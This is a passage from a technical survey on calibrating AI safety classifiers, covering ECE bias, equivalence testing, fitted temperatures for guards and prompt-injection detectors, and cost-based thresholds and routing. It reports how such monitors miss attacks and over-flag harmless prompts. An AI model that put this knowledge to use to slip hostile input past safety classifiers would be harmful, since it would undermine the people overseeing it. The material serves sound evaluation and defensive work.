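ECE can be too low because errors cancel within a bin, or too high because of chance, so sources that disagree about the direction of the bias can both be right. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) corrects for the upward bias and warns that its size can differ between models. In the example above, a perfectly calibrated guard has an expected ECE of 0.05 if its confidences are near 0.9, but 0.016 if they are near 0.99. Ranking two such guards by ECE would favour the second, even though both are perfectly calibrated.

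The remedy is to estimate the bias and subtract it. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes how to do this for each bin. Suppose a bin has 20 items with an average confidence of 0.90, and 17 of them are correct, so the measured gap is 0.05. If the true accuracy were the observed 0.85, the gap in new samples of 20 would average 0.076. The estimated bias is therefore 0.026, and the corrected gap is 0.024. The correction is incomplete because a bin in which every label is correct appears to have no noise. For the perfect guard with 200 items, the correction lowers the expected ECE from 0.05 to about 0.03.

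A bootstrap interval for ECE is also too high, because resampling adds a second round of noise to every bin. After Khan and Misri fitted separate temperatures, Laya's average ECE was 0.073, near the bottom of its bootstrap interval of 0.068 to 0.127. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) builds an interval from a bias-corrected estimate, for a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. In its experiments, this method detected errors better than resampling did. A developer who reports a plain bootstrap interval should at least report the chance value beside it.

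An ECE close to its chance value means the sample shows no sign of bin-level miscalibration. This is reassuring only if the sample is large enough to reveal it.

### Why a non-significant result is not proof

Most calibration tests, including recent ones that avoid bins such as the two in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), assume that the guard is calibrated and look for evidence that it isn't. If a test finds no such evidence, the guard may be calibrated or the sample may be too small. The guard in the earlier example gives 0.9 and is right 86.2% of the time. With 200 items, a test of T = 1 would miss this error more than half the time. Labelling fewer items would make a miss more likely, so a developer who wanted to report a calibrated guard would have a reason to label fewer.

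Large samples have the opposite problem. With 50,000 items at a confidence of 0.9, the test would usually reject a guard whose correct T is 1.02, even though its probabilities are off by only 0.4 percentage points. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that a large enough sample will always lead to rejection, because no real model is perfectly calibrated.

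Equivalence testing avoids both problems by assuming that the error is larger than the tolerance and concluding that the guard is good enough only if the data rule this out. For T, the whole interval has to lie inside the tolerated range. With 200 items, the platform that can accept 0.91 to 1.09 could not conclude that the guard is good enough, because the interval of 0.83 to 1.27 contains 1 but extends beyond that range. Even if the fitted T were exactly 1, the guard would narrowly fail with 1,000 items, but it would pass comfortably with 5,000. Because a small sample makes the guard more likely to fail, the developer has a reason to label more items.

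The same reasoning works for the whole reliability curve. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022), in *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, construct a band that contains the entire true curve with, say, 95% confidence. They assume only that a higher score never means a lower risk. They sort the items by score, take every run of neighbouring items and compute an exact binomial interval for its share of unsafe items. Because risk never falls as the score rises, the lowest-scoring item's risk is at most the run's upper limit, and the highest-scoring item's risk is at least its lower limit. Combining these limits over all runs, with a correction for their number, gives the band. If the band stays within ε of the diagonal, the guard is calibrated to within ε at that confidence level.

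Dimitriadis and colleagues say that the band needs at least 5,000 observations to be usefully narrow, although it is tighter near 0 and 1, where many guards give most of their scores. They applied it to a model that predicts low birth weight. The most common older test, which compares counts in bins, clearly rejected the model. But the band contained the diagonal everywhere and was very narrow below 10%, where most predictions were, so the error that the older test had detected was too small to matter. *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) describes the same reversed test for other kinds of outcome, such as counts.

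Few teams will have 5,000 human labels for each language and harm category, so a reasonable compromise is to require equivalence only for the overall T, the offset and the largest slices, and to describe smaller slices as untested.

### Deciding what to do

The worse a guard's calibration is, the less data it takes to improve it. Khan and Misri got most of the benefit from ten labelled items per question type. Laya needed a correction of about four on one question type, so even a rough estimate was a large improvement. The design note for the prompt-injection detector rules out fitting temperatures to slices of up to 1,054 items, because the fits would be unstable. For a detector with confidences around 0.995, 1,054 items only narrow T to between 0.86 and 1.19, which is too imprecise to improve on probabilities that may already be close to right.

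Corrections more flexible than temperature scaling need more labels. On Laya, Platt scaling needed about 20 items per question type to come close to temperature scaling and overtook it at 40, while isotonic regression needed about 80 to become competitive. These figures come from one model with large errors and from synthetic data with machine-made labels, so they are best treated as minimums for a guard with small errors.

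| Result of the checks | Decision |
|---|---|
| The intervals for T and the offset lie inside the tolerated range, and the diagrams show no large slice outside it | Leave the probabilities alone, even if a significance test rejects T = 1 |
| T is clearly outside the tolerated range, the offset is near zero, scaling lowers test NLL, and the slices err in the same direction | Scale with one temperature |
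| The offset is clearly not zero, slices need opposite corrections, or isotonic regression does much better than a temperature on the test split | Use a richer correction: Platt scaling, separate temperatures by slice, or isotonic regression if there are enough labels |
| The intervals contain both acceptable and unacceptable values | Collect more data, and until then choose thresholds by their measured false alarms and misses |

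## Which safety classifiers needed a temperature in published tests

In published tests, general-purpose models prompted to act as moderators needed the largest temperatures, up to 9.0. Temperatures for fine-tuned models ranged from about 1, where scaling changes nothing, to 5 or more. The evidence is uneven because few guard developers publish a fitted temperature. Some of the clearest results come from prompt-injection detectors and general decision models, which are used for related but different tasks.

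### General-purpose models prompted as moderators

Hu took about 1,400 items, half harmful and half harmless, from seven public safety benchmarks, roughly 200 from each. Six open models from 2023 and 2024 chose between A (flag the item) and B (do not flag it), and Hu rescaled the probabilities of the two letters to sum to 1. Hu fitted a temperature to a random half of the items by minimising NLL, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The NLL column in the table gives the loss before scaling.

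| Model | Accuracy | NLL before | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.678 | 0.73 | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.745 | 1.26 | 5.7 | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.864 | 1.53 | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.827 | 1.51 | 6.2 | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | 2.44 | 8.1 | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 1.42 | 9.0 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

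All six models were badly overconfident. Giving every item a probability of 0.5 would produce an NLL of 0.693, and all six did worse, including Qwen2.5-32B, which labelled 86% of the items correctly. Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. With 700 test items, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance, so Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2.5-32B had little measurable calibration error after scaling.

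ECE alone does not show how large a temperature a model needs. OLMo and Qwen2.5-32B had the same ECE before scaling but needed very different temperatures. If a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, OLMo's average confidence was about 0.80 and Qwen's was about 0.99. Qwen made fewer mistakes but assigned them probabilities near 1, so its logits needed a much larger correction.

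Llama-3.1-8B still had an ECE of 0.118 after scaling, probably because most of its mistakes were false positives. It flagged 85% of harmless items and missed only 8% of harmful ones. Its ECE figures by true label, given in the previous section, show the same imbalance. OLMo has the opposite imbalance. It missed 54% of harmful items, and its ECE was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones.

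The fitted temperatures had a standard deviation across splits of 0.2 to 0.4 for five of the models and 1.2 for Llama, so sampling noise cannot explain values this far from 1. Each temperature applies only to the prompt it was fitted on. When Hu swapped the letters, so that A meant "do not flag", Llama's false-alarm rate on the XSTest benchmark fell from 97% to 33%. Part of Llama's confidence in "flag" probably came from a bias towards the letter A. A developer who changed the order of the options would have to fit the temperature again.

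Hu also measured how much human review would help. Sending the least confident half of the items to reviewers cut Gemma's error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo's only from 32.2% to 24.7%. Scaling did not change these results. OLMo gained the least from review despite having one of the lowest ECEs.

Newer general-purpose models have the same problem. Geuter and colleagues' temperature of 7.2 for Gemma 4 31B on yes/no questions is within the range Hu found. Jothi asked five models available in October 2026, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss 120B, to write a probability for each possible answer to 10,238 questions, about a quarter of them on request safety. Depending on the model, 23% to 67% of answers shared the model's highest stated confidence. Fewer than 95% of those answers were correct for every model, so no threshold on stated confidence could select a set of answers that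 was 95% correct. Temperature scaling would not help, because answers with equal confidence would still have equal confidence after scaling.

Dedicated guards had lower calibration error than general models in Hu's tests, mostly because they were more accurate. Hu ran four guards from 2024 (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, ShieldGemma and Aegis) on six of the seven benchmarks. On benchmarks that did not overlap with a guard's training data, the guards' ECE averaged 0.13, against 0.205 for the general models. Hu's error rates imply an average accuracy of about 81% for the guards and 74% for the general models. The implied average confidence was similar, about 0.94 for the guards and 0.95 for the general models, so the difference in accuracy accounts for about 0.065 of the 0.075 gap in ECE. Hu fitted temperatures only to the general models, so the comparison does not show how much correction the guards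 needed.

### Prompt-injection detectors tested on familiar data

A prompt-injection detector looks for text that tries to override a model's instructions, such as an order hidden in a web page. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned two small text encoders, DeBERTa-v3 and DistilBERT, as detectors on about 27,000 prompts. They trained each model with five random seeds and kept all versions of a source prompt in the same split. They fitted the temperatures on the same 3,989 validation prompts they had used to choose checkpoints. Both models trained for only two or three passes over the data, so there were probably few checkpoints to choose from and little bias from this reuse.

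| Average of five training runs | DeBERTa-v3 | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted T | 2.02 | 1.82 |
| ECE before and after scaling | 0.0114, 0.0052 | 0.0114, 0.0049 |
| Brier score before and after | 0.0116, 0.0108 | 0.0153, 0.0148 |
| False alarms on hard harmless prompts, before and after | 38.3%, 38.3% | 47.0%, 47.0% |

A temperature near 2 suggests that the detectors were clearly overconfident. Their ECE was still only 0.011, low enough to suggest good calibration, because they made very few mistakes. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so an overconfident model's ECE cannot exceed its error rate. Shire and Kim's results imply that DeBERTa-v3 mislabelled about 1.2% of the test prompts, so its ECE was close to that limit, and the detector assigned a confidence near 1 to almost every answer, including the wrong ones.

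For example, suppose a detector is right 98.6% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.9998. Its ECE is only 0.014, but the best temperature is

$$T = \frac{\ln(0.9998/0.0002)}{\ln(0.986/0.014)} = \frac{8.52}{4.25} = 2.0$$

With about 4,000 validation prompts, the 95% interval for such a temperature would be roughly 1.9 to 2.15, which is entirely above 1, so the detectors were overconfident.

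Whether the overconfidence matters depends on how a platform uses the score. The correction is about one percentage point for the average prompt, but a temperature of 2 changes a score of 0.09 to 0.24. Few prompts get scores in that range, so errors there barely affect ECE. But a platform that blocks anything above 0.09, as in the earlier example, needs those scores to be accurate.

The Brier score barely changed because scaling makes little difference to the squared error of a confident mistake. In the example, scaling reduces a mistake's squared error only from 1.00 to 0.97, while its log loss halves, from 8.5 to 4.3. Shire and Kim's more general explanation is that the Brier score of a very accurate detector depends mainly on how well it separates the classes, which scaling does not change.

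Scaling also did not reduce false positives on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 of these, such as questions about how to write a secure system prompt. They took 872 from public conversation and instruction datasets and wrote the other 600. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 38% and DistilBERT 47%, both before and after scaling, because a temperature cannot move a score across 0.5. In one of the DeBERTa-v3 runs, 32% of the prompts scored at least 0.9. Dividing the logit by 2.02 lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.75, which is still far too high for a harmless prompt. The temperature corrected the detectors' average overconfidence on data like their training data, but not their errors on this harder set.

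### Models fine-tuned on safety data

Na fine-tuned a guard with 2 billion parameters on about 123,000 labelled examples of text and images. The guard gives a probability without writing reasoning first. A single temperature reduced its ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%.

One temperature probably worked because the guard was overconfident by similar amounts on text and images. On text, its average confidence was 89.5% and its accuracy was 84.7%, a gap of 4.8 percentage points. On images, they were 83.5% and 79.9%, a gap of 3.6 points. If every item had the guard's overall average confidence, about 87%, the best T would be about 1.2. The true value may differ because confidence varies between items. Na does not publish the fitted temperature or say which data he used to fit it. If he fitted and tested it on the same items, the 1.5% is too low, but only slightly, because fitting a single number leaves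 little room for overfitting.

Na's design includes another temperature, unrelated to calibration. The guard compares its internal representation of an item with learned examples of safe and harmful content, and divides the similarity scores by 0.2. Na fixed that value before training, so the model learned its weights with the division in place. A paper that says a guard "uses a temperature" may therefore not mean temperature scaling, in which the developer fits the value to held-out data after training.

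For comparison, Na tested a reasoning guard whose verdict scores were nearly all zero or one. It kept only about a tenth of its recall when he set its threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless items. Temperature scaling would not recover the lost recall, because it doesn't change how the items are ranked. Using unrounded logits might help if rounding had created some of the tied scores.

The training data for Jothi's Beveridge models included request-safety questions. For yes/no questions, the eight-value grid search described earlier selected a temperature of 1.5 for Beveridge-Large-C, which has 0.4 billion parameters, and 1.0 for the much larger Beveridge-Pro-C. It selected 1.2 for a version of Beveridge-Pro-C trained further on web browsing. The further training may have changed the best temperature, but the grid is so coarse that the real change could be very small.

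| Request-safety results after scaling | Beveridge-Large-C | Beveridge-Pro-C |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Aegis 2.0 (2,538 questions) | 82.3% | 78.2% |
| ECE on Aegis 2.0 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| Share of Aegis 2.0 answers with confidence of at least 0.8 | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy on JailbreakBench (200 questions) | 84.5% | 84.0% |

Beveridge-Pro-C and Beveridge-Large-C still had a small real error after temperature scaling on Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset, since a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.01 on its 2,538 questions. Jothi had not finished the test without temperature scaling when he published these results. If the Aegis questions were yes/no questions, Beveridge-Pro-C's temperature was 1.0, which changes nothing, so its ECE was also 0.024 before scaling and this fine-tuned model needed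 almost no correction on safety data. It is unknown how much scaling improved Beveridge-Large-C.

### Recent guards on held-out benchmarks

Lek and colleagues compared thirteen guards on seven benchmarks that were not used to train their own guard, LLaDA-Guard. They did not fit temperatures, but their results show which guards may need one. The table gives results for nine of the guards, and lower values are better in every column.

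| Guard | Average ECE, seven benchmarks | Average ECE without PHTest | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.077 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.088 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 0.118 | 0.089 | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.119 | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.126 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.50 |
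| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.137 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.161 | 0.167 | 0.166 | 0.51 |

The second ECE column leaves out PHTest because Lek and colleagues used only its harmless prompts. Even a perfectly calibrated guard would have an ECE above zero on harmless prompts alone, for the reason given in the previous section. PHTest is useful for measuring false alarms, but including it in the average favors guards that rarely flag anything.

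Leaving it out drops Llama Guard 3 from second place to fifth and moves Qwen3Guard ahead of Llama Guard 4. WildGuard also moves ahead of Llama Guard 3, which agrees with Hu's results, where their ECEs were 0.092 and 0.155, respectively. LLaDA-Guard stays first.

Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard have similar ECEs, but Llama Guard 4's NLL is 3.5 times as high because it is more confident when it is wrong. ECE barely differs between a mistake made with 99% confidence and one made with 99.9999% confidence, but the NLL is 4.6 for the first and 13.8 for the second.

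Llama Guard 4's figures suggest that many of its mistakes were of the second kind. If a guard were always almost certain, its ECE, Brier score and error rate would all be about equal, and Llama Guard 4's ECE and Brier score are both 0.127. If about 12.7% of its answers were wrong and accounted for nearly all of its loss, the average cost per mistake would be 1.69/0.127, or about 13.3. That corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about two in a million. The same rough calculation for Qwen3Guard gives the correct label a probability of 1% to 5%. (If rounding had turned some of Llama Guard 4's probabilities into zeros, part of its NLL would depend on the floor that replaced them.)

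Llama Guard 4's NLL of 1.69 also implies that its best temperature on these benchmarks is above 1, although nobody fitted one. An infinite temperature would make every probability 0.5 and lower the NLL to 0.693. NLL has only one minimum as b = 1/T changes, and it is lower at b = 0 than at b = 1, so the minimum must be below b = 1. This argument does not apply to Qwen3Guard, whose NLL is already below 0.693. Some of Qwen3Guard's error may come from strict mode, and a temperature would not correct that.

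If a platform adds a guard's log-odds to those of other signals, a mistaken log-odds of 13 would outweigh almost any other evidence, but a second guard could correct a mistaken log-odds of 3 or 4.

The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. Llama Guard 4's ECE was 0.034 on XSTest-Response and 0.271 on BeaverTails, and Llama Guard 3's was 0.025 and 0.266. A developer can't predict either guard's calibration on their own traffic from a single figure. A later section covers that problem, Liu and colleagues' audit of nine older guards, and a comparison of Prompt Guard 2 with Jev.

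### A guard advertised as calibrated

Na and Lek et al. both describe their guards as well calibrated and publish measurements. Astroware advertises "calibrated" probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" on the model card for *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, a 2026 guard for user prompts, and recommends using them to set custom thresholds. The card gives F1, precision, recall, and false-positive and false-negative rates, but no ECE, NLL or Brier score. Its sample code applies a softmax to the logits of the two verdict words, with no temperature. The technical report, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), also describes the guard's signals and thresholds as calibrated.

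A classifier without a temperature may still give accurate probabilities, since fine-tuning could have calibrated them. But "calibrated" can also mean only that a developer has tuned the threshold, as when Astroware advises users to calibrate the threshold for each deployment.

The card's other figures allow two partial checks. The first uses the recommended threshold of 0.65. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the number of flagged items plus the number of unsafe items. Flagging one more item with a true probability p adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if

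$$p > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

If a guard is calibrated, its best threshold for F1 is half its best F1, so it is never above 0.5. HaloGuard's reported F1 is 0.909, which would put the threshold at about 0.45. A tuned threshold of 0.65 could mean that P(unsafe) is too high. It could also mean that Astroware wanted fewer false alarms than the best threshold for F1 would give, or that F1 hardly changes between the two thresholds. For one of Shire and Kim's detectors, the best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs, with almost no change in F1.

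The second check compares the threshold with precision, the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe. If a guard is calibrated, at least 65% of the prompts it scores at 0.65 or higher should be unsafe. On prompts in Indic languages, Astroware reports false alarms on 68.5% of safe prompts, misses on 5.8% of unsafe ones and an F1 of 66.2%. The F1 and miss rate imply a precision of about 51% for Indic languages, compared with about 52% for Southeast Asian languages and 77% for English.

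HaloGuard's probabilities were therefore too high for the prompts it flagged in those two language groups. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main cause, because Astroware reviewed failures on its main benchmarks and found that only about 3% of the false alarms were labelling errors. The English result is compatible with calibration but does not establish it, because precision at one threshold does not measure calibration across the rest of the scale. Anyone can run this check without a guard's logits if its threshold, recall and F1 are published.

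### Comparing results across studies

The table below includes Pinneri and Louizos's test of six guards from an earlier section because few studies have published temperatures for dedicated guards.

| Type of model | Test data | Source | Fitted T | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six prompted general-purpose models | Seven safety benchmarks, pooled | Hu | 2.7–9.0 | 0.125–0.368 | 0.035–0.118 |
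| Two fine-tuned prompt-injection detectors | Similar to the training data | Shire and Kim | 1.82 and 2.02 | 0.011 for both | 0.005 for both |
| One fine-tuned guard for text and images | Public moderation benchmarks | Na | Not published | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| Two fine-tuned decision models | Aegis 2.0 request safety | Jothi | 1.5 and 1.0 for yes/no questions | Not published | 0.034 and 0.024 |
| Six guards from 2024 | BeaverTails | Pinneri and Louizos | 0.96 to the cap of 5.0 | 0.047–0.484 | 0.056–0.385 |
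| Thirteen guards, mostly from 2024 and 2025 | Seven held-out benchmarks, averaged | Lek and colleagues | Not fitted | 0.088–0.258 | Not tested |

Changes within a row are more reliable than differences between rows. Shire and Kim's detectors had a lower ECE than Na's guard (0.005 versus 0.015), but that doesn't show they are better calibrated. The detectors made mistakes on 1% to 2% of prompts and Na's guard on 17% of items, so the detectors' ECE had much less room to rise.

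The studies also compute ECE in different ways. Hu and Jothi use ten confidence bins, and Shire and Kim use fifteen. Hu pools all items before computing the main ECE figures, while Lek and colleagues compute one ECE per benchmark and average the results. This choice can change how models rank. In Hu's test, OLMo has a lower pooled ECE than Gemma (0.127 versus 0.168), but a slightly higher average across the seven benchmarks (0.172 versus 0.171). Hu's pooled results for general-purpose models are therefore not directly comparable with Lek and colleagues' averages for guards.

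Hu, Shire and Kim, Na, Jothi, and Lek and colleagues all compute ECE from the confidence of the chosen label, so none of their results shows that P(unsafe) is calibrated. A developer who sets a blocking threshold based on how bad each type of error is would have to recompute ECE from P(unsafe). This is possible with Hu's released data, which include each model's verdict and confidence for every item.

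Published results for the same guard on the same dataset can differ. On BeaverTails, Pinneri and Louizos measured an ECE of 0.256 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, and Lek and colleagues measured 0.266. For the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, the figures were 0.484 and 0.211. A different number of bins could hardly explain a gap that large. Pinneri and Louizos found that ShieldGemma labelled only 48% of the responses correctly, so the two teams probably prompted it, selected items or read its scores differently. A developer who wants to reuse a published temperature would first have to reproduce the accuracy reported with it.

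## What one temperature cannot change or correct

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number. In a two-class guard, this does not change the label at a threshold of 0.5, the ranking of items by P(unsafe), or the ranking by confidence. Because scaling fits only one number, it can correct only some calibration errors.

### Labels and rankings

The proof needs only two facts about the sigmoid: it always increases, and σ(0) = 0.5. For log-odds z and any temperature T above zero,

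$$\sigma(z/T) > 0.5 \iff z/T > 0 \iff z > 0$$

so T has no influence on the label. If item 1 has a higher z than item 2, then z₁/T is also higher than z₂/T, and item 1 keeps the higher P(unsafe). Confidence is the larger of σ(z/T) and σ(−z/T), which equals σ(|z|/T), so the same argument applied to |z| shows that the ranking by confidence stays the same too.

Accuracy depends only on the predicted labels, and AUROC and AUPRC only on the order of the scores, so scaling does not change them either. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 47,611 prompts with Prompt Guard 2, Meta's pair of small prompt-injection detectors. Scaling cut the larger detector's NLL from 5.06 to 1.10, but its AUROC stayed at 0.757 and it missed the same 39,119 attacks. Lan and colleagues also sent its least certain verdicts to a second model for review. With or without scaling, bringing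 misses down to 1% required sending 91.89% of prompts. For the same reason, scaling did not change the false alarms of Shire and Kim's detectors or the benefit of human review in Hu's test.

With three or more labels, temperature scaling still cannot change an item's top label, but it can change how items rank by confidence. Suppose a guard assigns the labels "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe" probabilities of 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24 for one item, and 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for another. At T = 2, the top-label probabilities become 0.42 and 0.47, so the second item now ranks higher. Khan and Misri write that a temperature preserves the order of items within a question type, but this is guaranteed only for questions with two options.

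Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that always preserves the top label. With two classes, for example, changing the logit z to az + c, where a is positive and c is nonzero, moves the boundary from z = 0 to z = −c/a, and every item between those two points changes its label. Any linear correction other than temperature scaling can therefore change a guard's verdicts.

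### Converting a threshold

A threshold t on the scaled probability always has an equivalent on the raw one. Dividing the log-odds by T takes the T-th root of the odds, so the conversion raises the odds to the power T:

$$\frac{t_{\text{raw}}}{1-t_{\text{raw}}} = \left(\frac{t}{1-t}\right)^{T}$$

At T = 2, a threshold of 0.9 on the scaled probabilities blocks exactly the same items as a threshold of 0.988 on the raw probabilities. The scaled threshold has odds of 9, which correspond to raw odds of 9² = 81, or a probability of 81/82.

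Developers who choose a threshold directly from error rates therefore gain nothing from scaling. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores on harmless prompts, aiming for false alarms on 1% of them. Scaling would change the value of that percentile but not which prompts exceed it. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a guard that gives a risk score from 0 to 100. When labelled data are available, its developers try different thresholds and keep the one with the best F1, so the score need not be a probability. For users without labels, they offer fixed thresholds, such as 20 for strict moderation and 60 for loose. Rescaling the scores would change which items these fixed thresholds block.

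The equivalence can fail if the threshold search is too coarse. Shire and Kim tried thresholds in steps of 0.002, so their search could not separate items scoring between 0.998 and 1. Scaling with T = 2 would spread the same items from 0.957 to 1, a range that contains about 20 of the search's thresholds. A developer can avoid the problem by trying thresholds between the observed logits.

A more common mistake is to add a temperature to a guard already in use and leave the threshold unchanged. If the old threshold was 0.9 and the new temperature is 2, the guard no longer blocks anything with a raw score between 0.9 and 0.988. The developer has to lower the threshold to 0.75 to keep the old behaviour.

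### Routing between two guards

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an unconverted threshold can harm performance. The experiment used the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 for most items and sent hard ones to an 8-billion-parameter guard. Hard items are those the small guard gets wrong and the large one gets right. On WildGuardMix, one of the test sets, only 5.09% of items were hard. Perfect routing would have raised the F1 for detecting unsafe content to 0.81, from 0.67 with the small guard alone and 0.71 with the large one alone.

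One of Lee and colleagues' baselines sends an item to the large guard when the entropy of the small guard's verdict exceeds 0.5 bits, that is, when its confidence is below 0.89. They also fitted a temperature to the small guard and applied the same 0.5-bit rule to the scaled probabilities. The table gives the F1 for identifying hard items, averaged over six datasets.

| Routing method | Large guard: Llama Guard 3 8B | Large guard: Granite Guardian 3 8B |
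|---|---|---|
| Entropy above 0.5 bits | 0.347 | 0.365 |
| Entropy above 0.5 bits after temperature scaling | 0.166 | 0.198 |
| Trained router (SafeRoute) | 0.496 | 0.527 |

Scaling roughly halved the F1. For two classes, entropy falls as confidence rises, so the scaled and unscaled entropy rules rank items identically and differ only in how many they send to the large guard. A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence, which puts more items above the 0.5-bit entropy cut-off. At T = 2, for example, the rule would send every item with a raw confidence below 0.985 to the large guard. On WildGuardMix with the larger Llama Guard, the scaled rule's F1 was 0.105, barely above the 0.097 that sending every item to the large guard would give. Adjusting the cut-off for the temperature (to 0.83 bits at T = 2) would have reproduced the unscaled result exactly.

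The experiment therefore shows that 0.5 bits was a poor cut-off for calibrated probabilities, not that calibrated probabilities are worse for routing. But a better cut-off would not solve the whole problem because, as Lee and colleagues point out, even perfectly calibrated probabilities from the small guard do not indicate when the large guard would do better. If both guards are likely to get an ambiguous item wrong, sending it to the large guard wastes computation. Their router instead uses the small guard's internal state and learns from examples where the two guards differed. It beat the entropy rule on average, but not on the OpenAI Moderation dataset, where, with the larger Llama Guard, it scored 0.350 and unscaled entropy scored 0.417.

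### Thresholds derived from costs

Calibration affects decisions when the threshold is set by the relative harm of misses and false alarms, because scaling moves the probabilities while the threshold stays fixed. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the platform blocks anything with a P(unsafe) above 1/11, or about 0.09. Suppose a guard gives an item a P(unsafe) of 0.04, but the correct temperature is 2, which raises the probability to 0.17. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 10, the expected loss is 1.7 for allowing the item and 0.83 for blocking it. Blocking is therefore the better decision, but the platform would allow the item if it used the raw probability.

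The effect is larger when human review is a third option. Lan and colleagues use illustrative costs of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review. They choose their review ranges from calibration data instead of deriving them from these costs. If the reviewer is always right, allowing an item that has probability p of being harmful costs 100p on average, reviewing it costs 0.5 and blocking it costs 1 − p. The policy with the lowest average cost is then to allow items below 0.005, block those above 0.5 and review the rest.

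Changing the temperature cannot move an item across the upper threshold, because that threshold is 0.5, but it can easily move one across the lower threshold. If the correct temperature is 2, an item with a raw P(unsafe) of 0.004 has a true risk of 0.06. Using the raw score, the platform would allow the item at an expected cost of 6, when a review would cost 0.5. When misses are rare but expensive, the threshold is far from 0.5, where a wrong temperature distorts the odds most.

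These thresholds also depend on the reviewer. Lan and colleagues used a language model as the reviewer and set its threshold to avoid misses. On the calibration split, it missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of harmless prompts. At those rates, the expected loss from reviewing is 0.5 + 0.986(1 − p), which is always more than the 1 − p from blocking, so reviewing would never be the best choice, however well calibrated the guard was.

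### A perfect temperature with biased probabilities

A cost-based threshold needs accurate values of P(unsafe), and a good temperature does not guarantee them. Suppose a guard gives half of all items a P(unsafe) of 0.9 and the other half 0.1.

| Half of the items | P(unsafe) | Share truly unsafe | Confidence | Accuracy | P(unsafe) after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
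| Passed | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The guard's confidence is always 0.9 and its overall accuracy is 90%, so its ECE for confidence is zero. The log-odds are ln 9 for flagged items and −ln 9 for passed ones, and the slope that determines the best temperature is

$$\tfrac12(\ln 9)(0.90-0.85) + \tfrac12(-\ln 9)(0.10-0.05) = 0$$

The best T is therefore exactly 1, even with unlimited data. Yet P(unsafe) is five percentage points too high for every item. Any change in T that improves one half worsens the other. A temperature of 1.27 would correct the flagged items to 0.85 but raise the passed items to 0.15, three times their true risk.

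Platt scaling can move both halves in the same direction because it has an offset. It must give log-odds of ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.735 to the flagged half and ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.944 to the passed half. With z = ±2.197, the equations are

$$2.197a + c = 1.735, \qquad -2.197a + c = -2.944$$

and their solution is a slope of 1.065 and an offset of −0.605. The corrected probabilities match the true shares exactly, and NLL falls from 0.325 to 0.311.

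The five-point error leads the platform with a threshold of 0.09 to block every item in this example, including the passed half, which it should allow because the true risk is 0.05. If blocking a harmless item has a cost of 1 and allowing a harmful one has a cost of 10, the average cost for an item in that half is 0.95 if blocked and 0.50 if allowed. Out of 10,000 items, the platform needlessly blocks 5,000, of which 4,750 are harmless.

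An offset also changes verdicts at the 0.5 threshold. In this example the new boundary is at a raw P(unsafe) of 0.64, so any item between 0.5 and 0.64 would change from "unsafe" to "safe". That is usually desirable, since such items are more likely safe than not, but the developer must then measure the guard's false alarms and misses again. Offsets can come from class rebalancing in training or from a change in prevalence, which the next section covers.

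### Opposite errors in different categories

The same cancellation can occur between categories of content. Suppose a guard's confidence is always 0.9, but it is right on 95% of English prompts and 85% of Japanese ones, with equal numbers of each. The pooled accuracy is 90%, so the best single T is again 1. If the mistakes in each language divide evenly between the two labels, Platt scaling also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Separate temperatures of 0.75 for English and 1.27 for Japanese correct both, and NLL falls from 0.325 to 0.311, as in the previous example.

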